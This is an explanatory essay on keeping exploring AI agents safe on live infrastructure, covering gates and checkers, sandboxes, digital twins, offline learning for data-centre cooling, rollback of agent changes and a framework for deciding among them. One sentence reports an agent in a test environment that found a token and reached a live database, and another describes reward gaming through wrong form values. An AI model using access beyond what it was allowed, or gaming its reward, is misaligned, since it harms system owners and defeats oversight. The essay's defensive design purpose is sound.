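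Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, developed a method that briefly explains why no gate can satisfy limits that contradict each other from the start, so an operator can fix them before the agent runs. In the mine, the conflict appears only when an assumption about the world turns out to be false. Georgescu and colleagues use a monitor to detect this. When high water and methane occur together, the monitor pauses the agent, and a program rewrites the rules. The program first corrects the false assumption and, if no gate can then meet the limits, weakens a limit as little as it can. In tests on the mine pump and a video game, agents behind the adapting gate followed the rules and earned close to the best possible reward.

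Once the program has weakened a limit, following the rules gives less protection than before. The program looks for a small logical change, which is not necessarily the least harmful one. The mine's engineers should decide whether a flood or an explosion is worse, and they can do so in advance by ranking the limits. They also need to decide whether the pump should be on or off while the agent is paused.

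Agents often do not recover from a refusal on their own. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested two small language models on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, with a checker that could block actions and explain why. The checker intercepted forbidden actions in up to 94% of conversations, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. After at least one block, the better model completed 21% of its simpler tasks, and the rate on complicated shop orders was close to zero. Stronger models would probably recover more often. Failure to recover is more serious on live infrastructure, where an unfinished repair can cause damage.

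The gate can propose a safer action instead of only refusing. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of gate for language models that steer a simulated car around obstacles. One could only stop the agent when it predicted a crash. Cars with this gate reached their goal no more often than cars without one. This gate had the lowest crash rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it intervened, while a real car would have kept moving. The other gate, ReGuard, had learned to recognise danger several steps ahead and steer out of it. It had the highest success rate with all three models it protected.

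Adding a steering policy to the stop-only gate did not help much because the gate, like the one-step check in the server hall, often triggered only after a crash had become unavoidable.

ReGuard is still far from safe. When it controlled every move, 18.8% of its drives failed, compared with 13.2% for a similar controller that was given the exact position of everything. It detected only 56% of the actions from which its own steering could not recover. It learned in a simulator that reported each crash, so an operator would need a comparable simulator of the live system.

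Where a plant's ordinary controls can take over, as in the two buildings, the operator may not need to train a fallback at all.

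## Simulator, sandbox or live system

A gate can let some damage through, so an operator also has to decide how much exploration, if any, to allow on the live system. Some practitioners keep an exploring agent off the live system altogether. Others let it learn in a model of the system or from past records, or let it explore live once they know how to undo its mistakes.

### Never on the live system

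Verma (2026) takes the strictest position. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, a guide to training language models, describes an agent that completes tasks on websites for a user, such as changing the postal address on an account. Verma insists that the agent train on a copy of the site, against mock services, or in a dry run, which processes a command without carrying it out. An exploring agent will try actions nobody anticipated, and it may press a real delete button ten thousand times overnight if it can reach one.

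The guide sets out what the agent may touch at each stage:

| Stage | Where the agent may act | Irreversible actions | Human confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating good examples | Nowhere, it learns from logs | No | No |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse actions | Nowhere, it learns from logs | No | No |
| Reinforcement learning | Sandbox or mock services | No | No |
| Final tests before release | Dry run | No | Maybe |
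| Production | Live system | Only within limits on scope and rate | Yes, for risky actions |

In a sandbox, a disastrous action can be undone with a reset, so the agent can repeat a mistake as often as it needs to. The sandbox also limits the harm from mistakes in the reward. If the scoring program checks only that a form went through, the agent will learn to submit forms with the wrong values, and on a live site it would be entering wrong addresses for real customers. Logs cannot replace the sandbox at the third stage, because the algorithm Verma uses is on-policy and has to learn from the current policy's attempts.

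But a sandbox contains only what its builders copied. A mock payment service gives only the replies somebody wrote for it, so the agent never encounters any they left out. A chilled-water plant is also much harder to copy than a website. The copy must be separate from the live system. The PocketOS agent was working in a test environment when it found a token that gave it access to the live database.

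In the last row of the table, the released agent acts on the live system under limits and human confirmation, which together amount to a gate. Verma's rule therefore removes live learning but not the need for a gate, and an agent that stops learning at release cannot correct errors it learned in the sandbox.

### Testing in a digital twin

If engineers cannot copy a plant, they can model it instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Tropical Air Free-Cooled Data Center Control* (2020) uses a model so that no server overheats during training. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a controller trained in a simulator for similar reasons, on past sensor data and simulated conditions that Meta's data centres had not yet experienced.

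Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, go further and keep the simulator running next to the plant. Their digital twin is a model of a data centre that sensor readings keep up to date. It works as follows:

1. Engineers build the twin from equipment specifications and physics, then adjust it to match past records.
2. Several agents, with different algorithms and settings, train inside the twin.
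3. During operation, fresh readings update the twin, and the trained policies each propose an action.
4. The twin simulates every proposal. If one would break a limit, the program moves it to the nearest allowed action.
5. The program picks the best proposal, and an engineer may check it before it takes effect.

Step 4 is projection based on a detailed model. All the trial and error happens in step 2, where it can do no harm.

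In a case study, the best policy used 4.09% less energy than a conventional rule-based controller and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27 °C throughout. Zhang and colleagues measured this saving in the twin of a real data centre, not in the building. The saving is about twice the twin's average error for the power use of the whole cooling plant, which was 1.86%. That is encouraging, but the error was calculated from past records, and the twin could be less accurate for the new policy, which chose lower airflow and colder water than the conventional controller. Zhang and colleagues also published errors for six quantities, but not for the temperature of the air entering the servers, which is the one with the limit.

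Another weakness is that the same twin is used to both train and check the policies. If the twin underestimates how much a hot spot warms up at low airflow, an agent trained in it would learn to treat low airflow as safe, and the check in step 4 would repeat the error. It would be better to check the policies with a separately built model.

Zhang and colleagues support the design with a bound on how far a model can overstate a policy's value. If the model starts from the correct state, the bound is

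$$\hat{J}(\pi) - J(\pi) \le \frac{2\gamma R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha$$

Here Ĵ is the policy's value in a deliberately cautious version of the model, and J is its value in reality. R_max is the largest possible reward per step, γ is the discount factor, and α is the model's largest error, over all states and actions, in the probabilities of what happens next. With γ at 0.99 and α at 1%, the right-hand side is 198 R_max. A policy's total value can only lie between −100 and +100 R_max, so the bound allows almost any error. It becomes useful only when α is perhaps a hundredth of a percent, and nobody can check the worst case that closely on a real plant. The bound therefore shows that a better twin helps, but an operator can't use it to establish that a particular twin is good enough.

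Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the framework still needs broader tests in real data centres.

### Learning from records without exploring

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of records that the existing controls produced, without a simulator or trial and error. The best example is the live trial mentioned earlier, which saved 14–21%. Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to set the fan speed and water valve of every cooling unit in two server rooms that host a large video website. They had 20 months of records for one room and 15 for the other, about 320,000 samples in total.

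The danger in learning this way is that the agent may overrate an action that rarely appears in the records, with no trial to correct it. Zhan and colleagues guard against this in the objective, which in simplified form is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2 - \ell(s,\pi(s))\big]$$

The first term is the estimated long-run reward of the policy's action, weighted by λ. The second penalises the policy for deviating from a, the recorded action. The third comes from a model that predicts forwards and backwards in time. This term grows when the two predictions disagree, which suggests that the model is unreliable for that action.

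The data centre's operator let the agent control only four cooling units per room at first, then six, then all of them. The table shows how much less energy the cooling units used per kilowatt-hour of server energy than under the ordinary controls.

| Units under the agent's control | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15–18% | 14% |
| 6 | 16% | 16% |
| All (11 in A, 10 in B) | 21% | 20% |

The agent broke no temperature limit in more than 2,000 hours. At one decision every five minutes, that is about 24,000 decisions, so the true rate of breaches could be as high as one in 8,000. The agent saved about 5 kW in a room whose servers draw around 560 kW, counting only the room's air units and not the chillers. The ordinary controls ran in May and the agent took over all the units in the autumn, so the season may account for some of the difference. But in a separate test the agent and the ordinary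 controls each ran four units for two weeks, one straight after the other, and the agent was more efficient at every server load.

The result comes from a working building, so it is stronger evidence than the saving in the twin, but it is weaker evidence for gating because the agent's commands went directly to the cooling units and the temperature limit was only a penalty in its reward. Learning from records also does not by itself make an agent safe. On a small test system with 22 servers and a stricter limit of 22 °C, a widely used offline algorithm saved energy by letting the air get too warm.

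Records also contain little information about settings that nobody has tried, as the trial at Google showed. Zhan and colleagues' method stays close to past behaviour, so it can improve on the existing controls but is unlikely to find a very different way of running the plant. A new building would have no records to learn from. Zhan and colleagues recommend collecting new data and retraining every few months, which is a slow form of live learning because the new records include the agent's own choices.

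### Exploring live with a way back

The remaining position accepts live exploration but tries to make every mistake small or reversible. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) shows why reversibility matters, using simulated robot tasks in which a mistake can be made harder to undo without making the task itself harder. In one task, a point-sized robot has to pass a region that can pull it in more strongly than it can push. Agents that learned without resets got trapped more often as the region grew. When Shaik and Venkataraman weakened the pull just enough for the robot to escape, and changed nothing else, none of these agents stayed trapped. Agents that returned to the start after each attempt also kept learning.

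A gate could do part of the job of a reset. With the region at a quarter of its full size, 63% of runs ended in the trap without a gate and none did with the learned gate. At three quarters, the figures were 89% and 88%. A gate with perfect information from the simulator avoided the trap at every size, so the failures at three quarters came from the learned gate. In a second task, a robot arm pushed a cube near the edge of a table. At a hard setting, 95% of the cubes fell with no gate, with the learned gate and with the perfect-information gate, because each cube was already sliding and the arm could not get in front of it. The learned gate predicted almost every fall but could only call for help.

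For infrastructure, the counterpart of a reset is rollback, which returns the system to an earlier state. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built it into a group of language-model agents that repair faults in cloud systems. They score how bad the current state s is with a severity measure:

$$\mu(s) = w_1 |A| + w_2 |V| + w_3 |L|$$

A is the set of active alerts, V the set of broken service agreements and L the set of unhealthy machines. The weights are positive, and a complete outage counts as infinitely severe. The agents group their commands into transactions of at most 20. The system compares the severity just before and after each transaction. If severity has risen, a separate component undoes the changes in reverse order. Otherwise, the changes stay.

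Chen and colleagues call this transactional non-regression. They prove that, between transactions, the severity is never higher than when the agents started. This follows by induction because a transaction that is kept cannot raise the severity, and undoing a transaction restores the earlier value. The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time and that undoing restores the earlier state exactly. To support the second assumption, STRATUS refuses commands it cannot undo or converts them into ones it can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it.

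They tested the idea on 13 faults in emulated cloud systems, using GPT-4o, a model from 2024:

| Version | Faults repaired | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then try another repair | 9 | 812 seconds |
| One attempt only | 2 | 73 seconds |
| Try again without undoing | 3 | 1,222 seconds |

Retrying helped the agents little when the changes from their last attempt had not been undone. This is good evidence that undoing helps an agent explore, although these agents explored only by trying different repairs and did not update a policy from the results.

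On a live system, it matters that the guarantee doesn't cover what happens during a transaction. In one of the paper's examples, a repair with a faulty software version raises the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo returns it to 15, and users would experience the higher severity. The guarantee also doesn't limit time, because the limit of 20 applies to commands.

The severity measure can also miss harm. Deleting a database that nobody reads until the end of the month triggers no immediate alert, so the transaction would not be rolled back. If alerts and broken service agreements have equal weight, a repair that clears two alerts but breaks one agreement would count as an improvement.

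Restoring the earlier state exactly could also wipe out a repair that an engineer made in the meantime. Chen and colleagues note that perfect undo is still difficult, especially for an application's own data and for effects outside the system.

Rollback is also far from standard. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, calls it the rarest capability, and finds the ability to undo outside effects such as payments and deletions rarer still. An agent can undo only what it recorded when it acted, and most systems do not record enough. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) finds that the evidence for practices like those in STRATUS comes mainly from code repositories and test systems. *Learning to Explore* (2026) instead trains the agent to return to the previous state by imitating expert examples. That may make an agent bolder in a sandbox, but a recorded list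 of changes is more dependable on a live system.

Delayed deletion is the simplest form of rollback. Amazon's cloud customers used to have no way to recover a deleted storage volume unless they had a snapshot, or backup copy. AWS's *Recycle Bin adds support for Amazon EBS Volumes* (2025) announced a holding period during which customers can restore deleted volumes with their settings and data intact.

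AWS's *Considerations for Recycle Bin* explains that a deleted volume goes into the bin only if a retention rule covers it, and otherwise is permanently deleted at once. The first rule for volumes in a region may also take some time to become active. A gate should therefore check for a matching rule before it approves a deletion. Nobody, including the agent, can empty the bin by hand.

The bin also delays the reward for an agent trained to lower bills. AWS charges full price for a volume until the holding period ends, so the agent would see no saving for days and might learn that deletion is pointless. The operator can fix this by crediting the agent with the expected saving when it deletes a volume and removing the credit if anyone restores it.

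### A way to decide

An operator can choose between these positions by asking four questions about each kind of action, in this order:

1. **Can we undo it?** If not, look for a version that can be undone, such as moving a file instead of deleting it. If there is none, the agent should practise only in a sandbox, and a person should approve each real use.
2. **Will we notice the harm while we can still undo it?** If the harm appears after the holding period, or does not appear in any measurement, treat the action as irreversible.
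3. **How wrong is the simulator about this action?** Compare its error with the gain the agent is looking for, at the settings the agent would choose. If the error is much smaller, train and test in the simulator and release a fixed policy.
4. **How much data does the agent need, and do the records already hold it?** If they do, learn offline. If not, estimate how many live trials the agent needs and what a bad one costs. Explore live behind a gate only if that total is acceptable.

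The fourth question often has a rough numerical answer. To detect a difference δ between two settings when daily results vary with a standard deviation σ, a common rule of thumb calls for about

$$n \approx 16\,\frac{\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

days under each setting.

An agent controlling the cooling of a server hall, for example, might raise the target temperature by half a degree to save electricity. The operator can reverse this change in minutes. Thermometers and electricity meters show most harm quickly, but not wear on the compressor. A calibrated simulator can be accurate to a few percent near past settings but is less reliable further from them.

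If the hall's electricity use varies by 5% from day to day after adjusting for weather and server load, finding a 15% saving takes about two days under each setting. A 4% saving takes 25 days, and a 1% saving takes 400. So the agent should learn first from records or a simulator. Live exploration is reasonable for gains of several percent, but finding the last 1% this way would take more than two years. The gate should cap each change at half a degree and keep the ordinary controls ready to take over. The agent can begin with a few cooling units, as it did in the trial by Zhan and colleagues.

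Deleting unused storage volumes is a different case, because a deletion can be undone only during a holding period and the harm may appear after it ends. Suppose deleted volumes can be recovered for seven days, and a billing program reads one of them only on the last day of each month. If the agent deletes that volume on the 3rd, nobody notices until about three weeks after it is permanently lost. In a sandbox, the agent can learn to issue the commands correctly, but not which data somebody will need later.

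Live trials are also a poor source of data here. If one in 200 idle-looking volumes is still in use, the agent would have to delete about 600 to have a 95% chance of deleting one that is in use, and that deletion would be a real loss. Past access records are much better because they show which volumes went unused for weeks and were then used again.

The operator can still make mistakes in live trials easier to undo by having the agent disconnect a volume from its server instead of deleting it. Any program that needs the volume then fails with a visible error, and an engineer can reconnect the volume with its data intact. If nothing has failed after 35 days, a period that always includes a month's end, the gate can take a snapshot and let the volume go into the bin. A cap of, say, five disconnections a day keeps a mistaken rule from stopping many programs at once, and a person should approve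 any action on a volume that a yearly task might use.

The agent must not be able to change the retention rules either, since removing a rule would make later deletions permanent. *Amazon EBS launches Rule Lock for Recycle Bin to prevent unintended changes* (AWS, 2022) describes a lock against such changes for snapshots and machine images. For volumes, the simplest protection is to omit permission to edit those rules from every credential the gate can issue.
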